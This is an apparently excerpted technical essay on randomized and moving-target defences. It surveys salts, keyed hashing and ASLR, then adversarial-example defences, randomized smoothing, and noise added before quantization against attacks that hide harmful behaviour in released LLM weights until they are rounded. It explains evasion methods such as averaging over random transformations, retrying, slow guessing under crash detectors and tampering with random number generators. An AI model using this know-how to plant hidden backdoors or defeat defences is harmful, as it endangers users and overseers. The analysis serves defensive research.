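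The 2023 paper suggests fine-tuning models on random splits so that they refuse harmful requests however the tokenizer divides them. This could make retokenization less harmful to refusals and answer quality, but it might also make it a weaker defence. If a model treats all seven splits of "later" alike, changing the split will not disrupt an attack containing the word.

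## Why moving-target defences work in computer systems, and when they fail

Splitting text at random before a model reads it is a moving-target defence, which keeps changing or randomizing a system's configuration so that prepared attacks fail. Computer security has used such defences for decades. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) explains that attackers have an advantage against a fixed system because they can study it for as long as they like before attacking. It adds that moving the system deterministically loses the benefit, since an attacker can eventually predict the movement. Two of the clearest successes, in password storage and hash tables, stopped attackers from computing their attacks in advance.

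### Salted passwords

A login system should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, so that anyone who steals the file can't simply read the passwords. When a user logs in, the system hashes what they type and compares the hashes. A thief can still hash a list of likely passwords and look for matches. In *Password Security*, an account of the Unix password system, Morris and Thompson (1979) estimated that their computer could test a dictionary of 250,000 words in about five minutes. A dictionary search found about a third of a collection of 3,289 real passwords. A thief could also hash the dictionary once, keep the table, and use it to crack new passwords in milliseconds.

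Unix therefore began adding a salt, a random 12-bit number, to each password before hashing it, which gave each password 4,096 possible hashes. A table covering the whole dictionary would need about a billion entries and take 15 days to compute instead of five minutes. Systems without salts remained easy targets. Oechslin (2003), in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, cracked 99.9% of alphanumeric Windows password hashes in 13.6 seconds each, using 1.4 GB of prepared data.

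The salt is stored in the same file as the hash, so an attacker who steals the file can read both. The salt only has to be unknown while the attacker is preparing the table. Because the attacker can then read it, the salt does not make one particular password harder to find from scratch. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's current rules, require a salt of at least 32 bits. They also recommend processing each hash with a secret key stored elsewhere, which makes guessing impractical for an attacker who has only the file.

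A random choice can have much less entropy than it appears to. Entropy is an attacker's uncertainty about the choice, measured in bits, and $n$ bits correspond to $2^n$ equally likely possibilities. Morris and Thompson describe a site that issued random passwords of eight letters and digits. A password chosen uniformly from all such strings would have about 41 bits of entropy, and trying them all would have taken 112 years. But the site's random number generator had only $2^{15}$ possible starting values, so the passwords had only 15 bits of entropy, and an attacker found every password in about a minute.

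### Keyed hash tables

Programs often store data in a hash table, which uses a hash of each item to choose one of many numbered buckets. Looking up an item is fast as long as each bucket contains only a few. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker who knows the hash function can prepare thousands of items that all land in the same bucket. The program then has to compare each new item with every earlier one, which takes

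$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons for $n$ items, or about four billion for 90,000.

Crosby and Wallach prepared roughly that many short strings for each of two versions of the programming language Perl, which used different hash functions. The strings for Perl 5.6.1 kept that version busy for 6,506 seconds, but Perl 5.8.0 handled them in less than two. The strings for 5.8.0 likewise slowed that version but not 5.6.1. A prepared attack therefore fails if the victim uses a different hash function, and a program can arrange this by drawing a random key at startup and using it to select one function from a large family. Users don't notice the change, because the table returns the same item whichever bucket holds it.

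Perl adopted a random seed in 2003 and Ruby in 2008, and Python has used one by default since version 3.3, according to Python Security's *Hash DoS*. Several of these early defences were weaker than they looked. 29C3's *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, a conference talk from 2012, presented attacks on two popular hash functions, MurmurHash and CityHash64, using strings that collided under any seed. Node.js' *July 2025 Security Releases* (2025) fixed a flaw, introduced by a new hash function, that again let attackers generate collisions without knowing the seed.

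Attackers could recover the key from other hash functions. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, recovered Python's 128-bit key from only two hash values. They also criticized the simple keyed function that Crosby and Wallach had recommended, because an attacker who learns which items collide can solve for its key. A lookup takes slightly longer when two items share a bucket, so an attacker can find these collisions by timing enough lookups.

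SipHash is a keyed hash function designed so that its outputs look random to anyone without the key, even after they have seen the outputs for inputs of their choice. In one test, it took 141 processor cycles to hash 16 bytes, compared with 82 for CityHash and 600 for MD5, an older cryptographic hash. Python switched to SipHash in version 3.4. An attacker can still find collisions by trial and error, but has to send about $n^2$ strings to get $n$ that collide. A thousand colliding strings would take about a million attempts, which removes most of the benefit of the attack.

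### Guessing a memory address

Some programs copy input into a space in memory that is too small for it. The excess can overwrite the address where the program will continue, and an attacker can replace it with the address of useful code already in memory. If every copy of the program loads the same code at the same place, the attacker can look up the address beforehand. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) shifts the code by a random amount each time the program starts. An attacker who guesses the address wrong usually crashes the program.

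Suppose there are $N = 2^n$ equally likely layouts and each guess is right for exactly one of them. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try every possibility once. The right one is equally likely to come first, second or last, so the expected number of guesses is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2} \approx 2^{n-1}$$

If the program draws a new layout after every failure, earlier guesses rule nothing out. The attacker makes one guess and, with probability $1 - 1/N$, is back at the start. The expected number $E$ therefore satisfies

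$$E = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)E, \quad \text{which gives} \quad E = N = 2^n$$

Re-randomizing after each failure only doubles the attacker's expected number of guesses, as much as adding one bit of entropy would. With 16 bits of entropy, that number rises from about 32,768 to 65,536.

Shacham, Page and colleagues derived this result in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004) and tested how long that many guesses would take. They attacked the Apache web server on 32-bit Linux, after adding a flaw modelled on a real one. Only 16 bits of the relevant address were random. Whenever a wrong guess crashed one of Apache's worker processes, the server started another with the same memory layout. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and never more than 810. The last column below extends that average to larger amounts of entropy, assuming the same guessing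 speed.

| Entropy | Expected guesses, fixed layout | Expected guesses, new layout each time | Average time, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 bits | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 58 minutes |
| 40 bits | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

A critic in the Dailydave thread about *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* objected that its result depended on Apache accepting 150 connections at once, which other server programs would not do. That was Apache's default setting, so the test was fair for Apache. A server that handled one connection at a time might take 150 times as long to break, but that is still only nine hours. Entropy matters far more than the number of connections. Shacham and colleagues estimated that 64-bit machines would have at least 40 bits available for randomization, and considered guessing on that scale impractical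 because someone would notice it.

### Leaks and partial guesses

The calculation assumes the attacker has to guess the whole layout. The ASLR system that Shacham and colleagues attacked moves an entire library by a single random offset, so one leaked address reveals the position of everything in the library. They describe an earlier attack that obtained such an address through a second kind of programming error. Shuffling the functions inside a library would make one leaked address less useful, but *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow et al., 2013) describes an attack that defeats this finer randomization too. The attack uses a leak repeatedly to read the running program's code, then assembles the exploit from what it finds.

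A crash can also reveal part of a secret value. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau et al., 2014) attacks servers that restart after crashing, overwriting secret values in memory one byte at a time. A crash shows that the guessed byte was wrong; otherwise it was probably right. If an attacker can test the two bytes of a 16-bit secret separately, each takes an average of 128.5 guesses, because a byte has 256 possible values. The attacker therefore needs an average of 257 guesses in total, compared with about 32,768 for guessing both bytes together.

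This trick requires the secret to stay the same after a crash. If the server drew a new one each time, the attacker would lose what they had learned with every wrong guess, and the expected number of guesses would go back up to about 65,536. Re-randomizing only doubles the work for an attacker who must guess the whole secret at once, but here it multiplies the work by about 255. It also limits how long a leaked layout is useful, a benefit that Shacham and colleagues acknowledge.

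Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, modelled this kind of gradual progress as a game over a group of servers. After $\rho$ earlier probes of a server, the next one succeeds with probability

$$1 - e^{-\alpha(\rho+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the attacker learns from each probe. With their standard value of 0.05, the first probe has about a 5% chance of success and the tenth has 39%. The defender can return the chance to 5% by reinstalling the server, but this takes the server offline for seven rounds of the game. Defenders who move too often therefore do some of the attacker's work themselves.

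### Noticing the failures

Thousands of crashes in a few minutes should be easy to notice, and ASLR's developers recommended pairing it with a program that detects crashes and reacts. Shacham and colleagues doubted this would help much. An administrator would probably need more than 216 seconds to work out what was happening. If the program shut down the server automatically, anyone could take the service offline by crashing it. Blocking the sender would not stop an attacker who controlled many thousands of hijacked computers and used each only once.

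An attacker can evade a tolerant detector by guessing slowly. If the detector reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and will find a 16-bit layout in about two and a half days on average. The same limit would be very effective with a 40-bit layout. Detection and entropy therefore work best together, because a limit on guesses is useful only if the attacker needs many more guesses than it allows.

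### Conditions for success

Moving-target defences vary widely in quality. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey of security experts that compared 39 techniques by cost and effectiveness. Randomizing addresses or a program's instruction set ranked best, and randomizing networks ranked worst. Cho and colleagues caution that the survey measured effectiveness only by how much work a defence creates for the attacker, so the ranking is weak evidence of how often attacks still succeed.

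The successes and failures above suggest six conditions, which also apply to randomized procedures in machine learning:

1. The choice is secret when the attacker commits to an attack. A salt can become public later because the table-builder needed it earlier. Someone who publishes a harmful model commits at the moment of upload, while someone attacking an online service can revise each attempt after seeing the last response.
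2. The choice has enough entropy, counting only differences that matter to the attack. Picking one of six image-scaling methods at random gives at most 2.6 bits, and less if two of the methods read the same pixels.
3. A wrong guess fails outright. The attacker should not be able to prepare one object that works for most values of the choice, like the strings that collided under every seed, or learn from a near miss.
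4. Failures are costly to the attacker, or the defender notices them in time to respond. Neither is true if the attacker can download the model and test attacks on it privately.
5. Nothing leaks the choice, whether through outputs, error messages or timing. If a leak is likely, the defender has to make a new choice before the attacker can use it.
6. Legitimate use is unaffected. A keyed hash table meets this condition almost perfectly, but random tokenization made Vicuna's answers worse. Sengupta and colleagues note that fear of degrading their service often deters cloud providers from changing a working configuration.

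### Attacks that degrade gradually

The third condition is probably the hardest to meet in machine learning. An exploit with the wrong address usually crashes the program, whereas an attack on a model often just becomes somewhat less effective when the model or input changes. Let $q$ be the probability that a prepared attack works under a fresh random choice. By the same reasoning as for addresses, the attacker needs $1/q$ attempts on average, so the defence is worth

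$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

bits, however many possible choices there are. For a 16-bit address, $q$ is 1/65,536 and the defence is worth the full 16 bits.

Random tokenization gives much less protection than its entropy suggests. Ten words with seven possible splits each give 28 bits of entropy, yet 52% of the attacks on Vicuna still worked under random splits. If each attack had a 52% chance on every attempt, the defence would add slightly less than one bit of protection, and an attacker would need about two attempts. In practice, the chance probably varies widely, with some attacks working under almost any split and others under hardly any. Allowing more splits would help only if it lowered $q$, the chance that an attack works on a given attempt.

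An attacker can also raise $q$ in advance by using expectation over transformation to prepare for many random choices at once. An attacker guessing addresses in the calculation above cannot do this, because each guess fits exactly one layout. Moving-target defences that switch between several models have the same weakness, since an attack that fools most of the models will usually still work after a switch. Failed attacks are also harder to detect than crashes, because a model that resists an attack may return an ordinary answer.

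## Randomizing inputs at inference time

An online service can randomly alter each input just before its model processes it, for example by slightly resizing an image. The usual aim is to disrupt adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer. An attacker can query the service repeatedly but cannot know in advance how the next input will be altered, and many researchers hoped this uncertainty would be enough to stop such attacks.

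### Averaging over the random draws

To build an adversarial example, an attacker usually follows the model's gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. A random transformation makes the gradient unreliable, because a direction that helps under one draw may not help under the next. Expectation over transformation gets around this by searching for a change that works well on average:

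$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[ f_y(t(x+\delta)) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of that change. The service draws a transformation $t$ from the distribution $T$, and $f_y$ is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, $y$.

Suppose a service randomly deletes one pixel from a four-pixel picture, and the model gives the wrong answer if the attacker's changes to the remaining three add up to at least 1.5. The attacker can change the pixels by a total of 2. An attacker who prepares only for the deletion of the fourth pixel might choose the changes (1, 1, 0, 0), which also work if the service deletes the third pixel but fail if it deletes the first or second. Changes of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) work whichever pixel is deleted, because the remaining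 three always add up to 1.5.

A real defence has too many possible draws to check them all. The attacker instead samples $k$ transformations at each step and averages their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\delta\, f_y(t_i(x+\delta))$$

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this method against several new defences. One defence resized each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at random in a frame 331 pixels wide, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its developers had tried an attack that averaged over a small, fixed set of combinations, and the model still classified 32.8% of the pictures correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations throughout the attack and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they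 counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model in all ten of ten trials. The chance of success under a fresh draw was therefore close to 1, so the 12,500 combinations added almost no protection by the measure in the previous section.

The same method defeated a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. Ten draws per step gave a useful gradient, and accuracy again fell to zero. Another set of defences included random cropping, and its developers had argued that it worked largely because the attacker did not know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues also reduced accuracy to zero against the strongest defence in this set.

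An evaluator who uses too few random draws can make a defence look stronger than it is. *DRIFT* (2025) measured the accuracy of a randomized image classifier against attacks with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 reduced accuracy by about 6 percentage points when the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, and by about 19 points when the limit was eight levels. The last 6 of those 19 points came from raising the number of draws from 10 to 20, so even 20 may have been too few.

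### A barrage of transformations

If one random transformation is too weak, a defender might combine many. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) did this in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their defence, BaRT, has 25 kinds of transformation, such as adding noise or reducing the number of colours, and applies up to ten to each picture. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team's own account, the defended model classified 36% of attacked ImageNet photographs correctly. The best earlier model in their comparison managed 1.5%, so they claim a 24-fold improvement. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 65% with the defence.

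The BaRT team had used expectation over transformation in its test, with up to 40 draws. Because some of the transformations have no usable gradient, the team trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used the imitation's gradient instead. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that these imitations were the weak point of the test. They rebuilt BaRT, because the original code and weights were not public, and attacked it on Imagenette, an easier ten-class part of ImageNet. They also used an automatic search to tune a second defence, limited to transformations with exact gradients, for maximum robustness.

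| Defence | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt BaRT | None | 88.1% |
| Rebuilt BaRT | Gradients from the imitations | 52.3% |
| Rebuilt BaRT | Gradients that ignore the transformations | 36.5% |
| Rebuilt BaRT | Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% |
| Tuned defence | None | 89.0% |
| Tuned defence | Standard expectation over transformation | 70.8% |
| Tuned defence | Improved version | 6.3% |

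The imitations did worse than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. One likely reason is that the small network could move information only a few pixels, while cropping a picture can move it much further. Against the tuned defence, an improved attack still averaged over random draws, but used a better measure of success and a better rule for updating the picture. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 29.9%, compared with 33.8% for the standard attack.

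Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the tuned defence on attacked pictures. This helped on CIFAR-10, but the defence was still less robust than deterministic models trained on attacked pictures.

The BaRT team's second argument was that attacking their defence takes a lot of computation. Running all their attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of NVIDIA's servers, and they compared this to cryptography, where a system is secure if breaking it takes too much computation. The comparison is weak, because the improved attack on the tuned defence made progress against all the combinations at once. Athalye and colleagues also object to counting slowness as robustness, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds.

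### Why the model's indifference helps the attacker

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gave a more general reason to doubt these defences. A random transformation interferes with an attack only if it changes how the model responds. But it also interferes with ordinary inputs, so the developer trains the model to give the same answer whichever transformation it receives. The better this training works, the less the transformation disrupts an attack. The same dilemma arose with random tokenization.

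*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks a system in which a small model on a device answers when it is confident and sends other pictures to a larger model in the cloud. The attack overloads the cloud by making the small model unsure, and it raised the share of pictures sent there from 46.3% to 99.9%. The paper also tests 12 ways of processing the pictures first, including three levels of random noise and random resizing. Against an attacker who ignored the processing, the best of the 12 lowered the share to 85.6%. When the attacker accounted for the processing, using eight draws per step for the random methods, the share returned to at least 99.8% in every case. The processing also reduced the small model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 6.1 points.

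### Trying again

Some attacks work only under a few draws, and an attacker can then simply resend the same input. Let $p$ be the chance that it fools the model under a fresh draw. It fails once with probability $1-p$, and if the draws are independent it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 50$, this is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A defence that stops 95% of attempts therefore stops only about 8% of attackers who try 50 times. To keep the chance of success over 50 attempts below 10%, the defender would have to reduce $p$ to about 0.2%.

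*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) uses the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by resubmitting inputs until a randomized defense makes a mistake. The paper tests a classifier that adds random noise to several copies of a picture and takes a vote among the results. One version drew new noise for every query, while the other reused the same noise. The simulated attacker only resubmitted ordinary test pictures and needed just one mistake to succeed. The random version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with the original design's 100 copies per vote, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level.

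The formula assumes that every input has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. If half of an attacker's inputs work 10% of the time and the other half never work, the average is still 5%, but after 50 attempts with each input, only about half of the inputs will have worked at least once. This matters little to an attacker who needs one success and can prepare several inputs.

Limiting queries would help, as would detecting repeated submissions of the same picture. Making the random choice once per input also means an attacker gains nothing by resending an identical input. But if the service derives its noise from a hash of the input, the attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel imperceptibly. Lucas and colleagues used the same noise for every input, which prevents this but leaves a fixed system for the attacker to study.

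### Two recent defences that avoid fresh noise

Repeated queries can also reveal what the noise hides. If a service adds independent noise to its answers, averaging $n$ answers to the same question divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 queries leave a tenth of it. The designs in two papers from 2026 are deterministic for this reason.

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a defence against competitors who copy a classifier by training another model on its recorded answers. The defence distorts the probabilities the classifier reports but leaves its top answer unchanged. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the copy's accuracy from 47.3% to 30.0%. In an optional version, a randomly chosen share of inputs gets a stronger distortion that can change the top answer. The service makes this choice once per input, so repeating a query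 reveals nothing new. The drawback is that the same inputs are wrong every time, although Ullah and Khojasteh argue that customers may prefer this to answers that keep changing.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) considered attackers who cannot see the model's weights in *Dashed Line Defense*. Such an attacker can make small changes to a picture and keep those that bring the reported scores closer to a wrong answer. The defence misreports the scores so that some improvements look like setbacks. In a random version, a coin flip decides which of two distorted scores to report. An attacker can repeat the query until both have appeared, then always use the higher one, which is a reliable guide to progress. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes five queries on average with a fair coin, but the correct figure is three, because the first query always shows one score and the other takes two more queries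 on average. They made the deterministic version the default because it reports the same score every time.

The main tests did not include the repeated-query attack, and in them the random and deterministic versions did about equally well. Those tests also give some support to adding random noise to inputs. An undefended image classifier got 1.6% of pictures right under the most damaging of four search strategies, each limited to 2,500 queries. With noise, it got 46.4% or 53.1% right, depending on the noise level, compared with 60.9% for the deterministic defence. Noise therefore hampers an attacker who has to learn from scores, at least one who does not repeat queries and average the answers.

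### Rotating pools of models

A service can also switch between models in a pool. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested several such pools on Android and Windows malware. Dynamic pools may use a different model for each query. Hybrid pools keep giving the same answer to a given input until a trigger, such as a certain number of queries, causes them to replace or retrain their models.

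The attackers did not know they were facing a pool of models. The weaker one saw only the final verdict, "malware" or "benign", and trained a varied set of surrogate models on the verdicts for at most about 100 programs. The attacker then altered a piece of malware without breaking it, and submitted it only if it fooled a set share of the surrogates, such as 75%. This is a form of expectation over transformation in which the model is chosen at random. Rashid and Such report high rates of evasion, and their new strategies raised the rate by up to 50% over earlier ones. They could also work out how some pools made their predictions. An attacker can recognize a dynamic pool if it returns different verdicts for the same program.

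Model pools fail because models trained for the same job tend to share weaknesses. If a service chooses at random among five models and one piece of malware fools four of them, the choice has 2.3 bits of entropy but gives only 0.3 bits of protection.

### A secret that lasts

In keyed preprocessing, the defender instead draws a secret key once and uses it to select a transformation, such as a rearrangement of the 256 possible values of a byte. The defender trains the model on transformed data and applies the same transformation to every input. The model only has to work with that key, so it can be accurate without becoming insensitive to which key is used.

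| | Fresh noise for each input | Lasting secret key |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must handle | Every likely draw | One transformation |
| Result of sending the same input again | Another chance to succeed | The same answer |
| What many queries can reveal | The average behind the noise | How the keyed model behaves |
| Effect of a leak | Exposes one past draw | Exposes the system until the owner changes the key and retrains |

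*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small secret can help protect a real service. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published its production model, so an attacker could prepare a file privately. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. A malicious document could then go to a scanner designed for another kind of file and escape detection.

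The researchers designed a defence for a service that keeps a small set of secrets, which they compare to cryptographic keys and address randomization. Google deployed it in Gmail. An attacker with substantial resources who could change 50 bytes succeeded against the defended model only 20% of the time. This is a large improvement over a fully public model, but some of it comes from denying the attacker an exact copy of the model. The attacker can still test files on the live service, or train a similar model and develop an attack on it that may also work on the real one.

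If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, the defence provides 2.3 bits of security, however long the key is. An attacker with ten different malicious files, each with an independent 20% chance, would get at least one through 89% of the time. In practice the chances are probably related, because the same key applies to every file. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is useful if it makes the model hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. They do not claim to have solved the problem.

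### When an unpredictable choice does help

Game theory gives a sound reason to randomize. Suppose a defender has two classifiers, A and B, and for a given image one small change fools A and another fools B, but no small change fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows which one it is always wins. If the defender instead flips a coin to pick the classifier after the attacker has chosen a change, either change works only half the time. A random choice between strategies, called a mixed strategy, can therefore do better than any fixed choice.

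If the defender picks one of $m$ classifiers at random for each input, and no change fools more than one, the attacker's chance falls to $1/m$. This holds for a single attempt, and it matters most where a failed attempt ends the attack. With two classifiers, a second independent attempt raises the attacker's chance from 50% to 75%. The defense also needs classifiers with different weaknesses, which the malware pools apparently lacked. A defender who can run both classifiers on every input does better to refuse to answer when they disagree. This catches any change that fools only one of them, without randomness, but it also rejects some ordinary inputs.

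### Randomized smoothing

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from one of its case studies that randomness seldom helps a defence that has no principled reason for using it. Randomized smoothing, the voting method that Lucas and colleagues tested, does have such a reason. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. It also certifies a distance within which no change to the picture can alter that answer.

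Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from the picture. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves a copy on the right side of the boundary with probability

$$p_A = \Phi(d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Solving for $d$ gives the distance to the boundary. Real boundaries bend, but a flat one is the worst case for any given $p_A$, so the certified radius is

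$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

If 90% of noisy copies are classified correctly and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. If only half are, the radius is zero. The program cannot compute $p_A$ exactly, so it classifies a large sample of copies, uses a conservative estimate, and returns no answer if the vote is too close.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the method and the amount of noise, because it concerns the average over all possible noise, and a small change to the picture can shift that average only slightly. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a classifier averaged over all its random transformations is itself deterministic, and argues that an attack should count only if it fools a close approximation of this average, since otherwise a few lucky draws can pass for a success. This is a fair test of the ideal classifier, but a real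 service that averages only a few copies can still be fooled by lucky draws.

Lucas and colleagues attacked smoothing with fresh noise and with fixed noise, and found the two equally robust once each vote used about five noisy copies of the input. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining the copies. The fixed and random versions were also almost identical for a defence that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with a trained model.

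Their third case is less clear. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which is meant to remove the attacker's change too. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that most of the robustness survives without randomness, but a loss of 21 points is not small. But three patterns provide only 1.6 bits of entropy, and an attacker who knew them could average over all three. Part of the apparent benefit of randomness may therefore come from an attack that did not fully adapt.

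*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that attacks prepared under different random choices had little in common, with an average correlation of 0.08. The paper argues that even expectation over transformation leaves a mismatch, because the defence makes a new random choice when it classifies the finished picture. This is good evidence that randomness can lower the success rate of a single attempt on these defences, but an attacker can still retry, and each new random choice is another chance to succeed.

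The smoothing certificate covers a change to an image only if the distance between the original and changed pixel values is less than $R$. It would not cover an image-scaling attack, which replaces the whole picture the model receives. Smoothing also requires the model to classify many noisy copies of the input for every answer, and the noise can hide details the model needs.

### A faulty source of noise

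Because the certificate is a calculation about noise, it is only as reliable as the program that generates the noise. Take a picture at a distance of 0.3 from a flat boundary, with $\sigma = 0.5$. About 73% of noisy copies should get the right answer, which gives the correct radius of 0.3. Now suppose that an attacker has tampered with the random number generator so that the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The copies stay closer to the original, so about 88% get the right answer. The program still assumes that $\sigma$ is 0.5, and it reports

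$$R = 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$$

This is twice the true distance. An attacker could cross the boundary with a change of 0.31, well inside the supposedly safe radius, without touching the model or its training data. Measuring the spread of the noise would expose this fault, but a subtler one could distort the votes while leaving the noise's average and spread correct.

The estimate of $p_A$ assumes that the noise is independent of the picture, and predictable noise can break this assumption. An attacker who can predict the program's 100 noise patterns can search for a picture that the program misclassifies under those patterns, even though it would classify the picture correctly under most others. A fixed seed that the attacker knows has the same weakness, so the experiments in which fixed noise held up do not by themselves show that the formal guarantee still holds. Using more copies reduces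 the danger, because a larger sample is harder to make unrepresentative. A cryptographic generator with a secret seed prevents the attacker from predicting the noise.

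## Noise and changed rounding as defences for released weights

Someone who publishes a harmful model cannot change it after the upload and usually never learns what a particular user did with the file. A user who adds randomness after downloading the model is therefore in a better position than an online service that randomizes its inputs. The simplest method is to add a little random noise to every weight just before quantizing.

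### How noise undoes the clean-up

In the interval attack, the attacker makes a harmful model look innocent by moving its weights without letting any of them cross a rounding boundary. Noise pushes some of them across. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a weight at distance $d$ from a boundary crosses it whenever the noise in that direction exceeds $d$, which happens with probability

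$$\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

The attacker's toy block from the section on quantization was (0.8, 0.25, −0.55, −0.1). It totalled 0.4 and passed inspection, but it rounded to (0.8, 0.4, −0.4, 0), which totalled 0.8 and misbehaved. Suppose the user adds noise to the last three weights but not to the largest, so the rounding boundaries don't move.

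| Weight | Nearest boundary | Distance | Chance of crossing, σ = 0.02 | Chance of crossing, σ = 0.1 | Rounded value after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 31% | 0 instead of 0.4 |
| −0.55 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 31% | −0.8 instead of −0.4 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | almost zero | 16% | −0.4 instead of 0 |

A single crossing lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.4 and makes the block harmless. The chance of at least one crossing is about 1% with the weaker noise and 60% with the stronger. Every crossing in the table lowers the total because the attacker had lowered all three weights during the clean-up, bringing them close to the boundaries below. The noise is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it, but weights this close to the boundaries below are more likely to cross those than the ones above.

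Adding enough noise before rounding keeps the errors from accumulating in the direction the attacker chose. In the first section's example, three weights of 0.6 all rounded up to 1. If the user first adds noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, a weight of 0.6 rounds to 1 about 54% of the time, to 0 about 41% of the time, and to 2 or −1 otherwise, so its average after rounding is 0.60. The errors in three weights can still add up by chance, but over millions of weights they largely cancel, and the quantized model behaves more like the one that passed inspection.

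### How much noise a real model needs

Egashira and colleagues' GGUF study gives the average interval width in Qwen2.5-3B as 0.00068 for LLM.int8() and 0.0070 for NF4. A weight in the middle of an average LLM.int8() interval is 0.00034 from each boundary. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.0001$ moves it out of the interval with probability $2\Phi(-3.4)$, or about 0.07%. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the probability is $2\Phi(-0.34)$, or about 73%.

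The 2024 attack on language models shows a similar jump between these two noise levels, though on a different model. Egashira and colleagues added noise to their attacked Phi-2 and then quantized it with LLM.int8():

| σ | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | HumanEval, full precision | HumanEval, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 48.8% | 47.0% |
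| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 9.8% | 13.8% |

With noise at $\sigma = 0.001$, the quantized model writes secure code almost as reliably as the full-precision one, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rises to about the same level as the full-precision model's. This is to be expected if the noise lets the clean-up survive quantization. At 0.01, almost all the code is free of the tested vulnerabilities, but the model can hardly program any more. Egashira and colleagues call the defence promising but warn that noise may have effects that do not show up in benchmarks.

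The effect of noise on NF4 is harder to explain. NF4's intervals are ten times as wide, so with $\sigma = 0.0001$ a weight in the middle of one is 35 standard deviations from the nearest boundary and will never cross. Yet *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) found that this much noise stopped an attacked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from mentioning McDonald's. Without noise, the NF4 version mentioned it in 82% of its answers. This is probably because the attacker's clean-up moves any weight that strays outside its interval back to the nearest edge, leaving many weights there. For those weights $d$ is zero, so even tiny noise carries them across half the time.

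### Choosing the noise level

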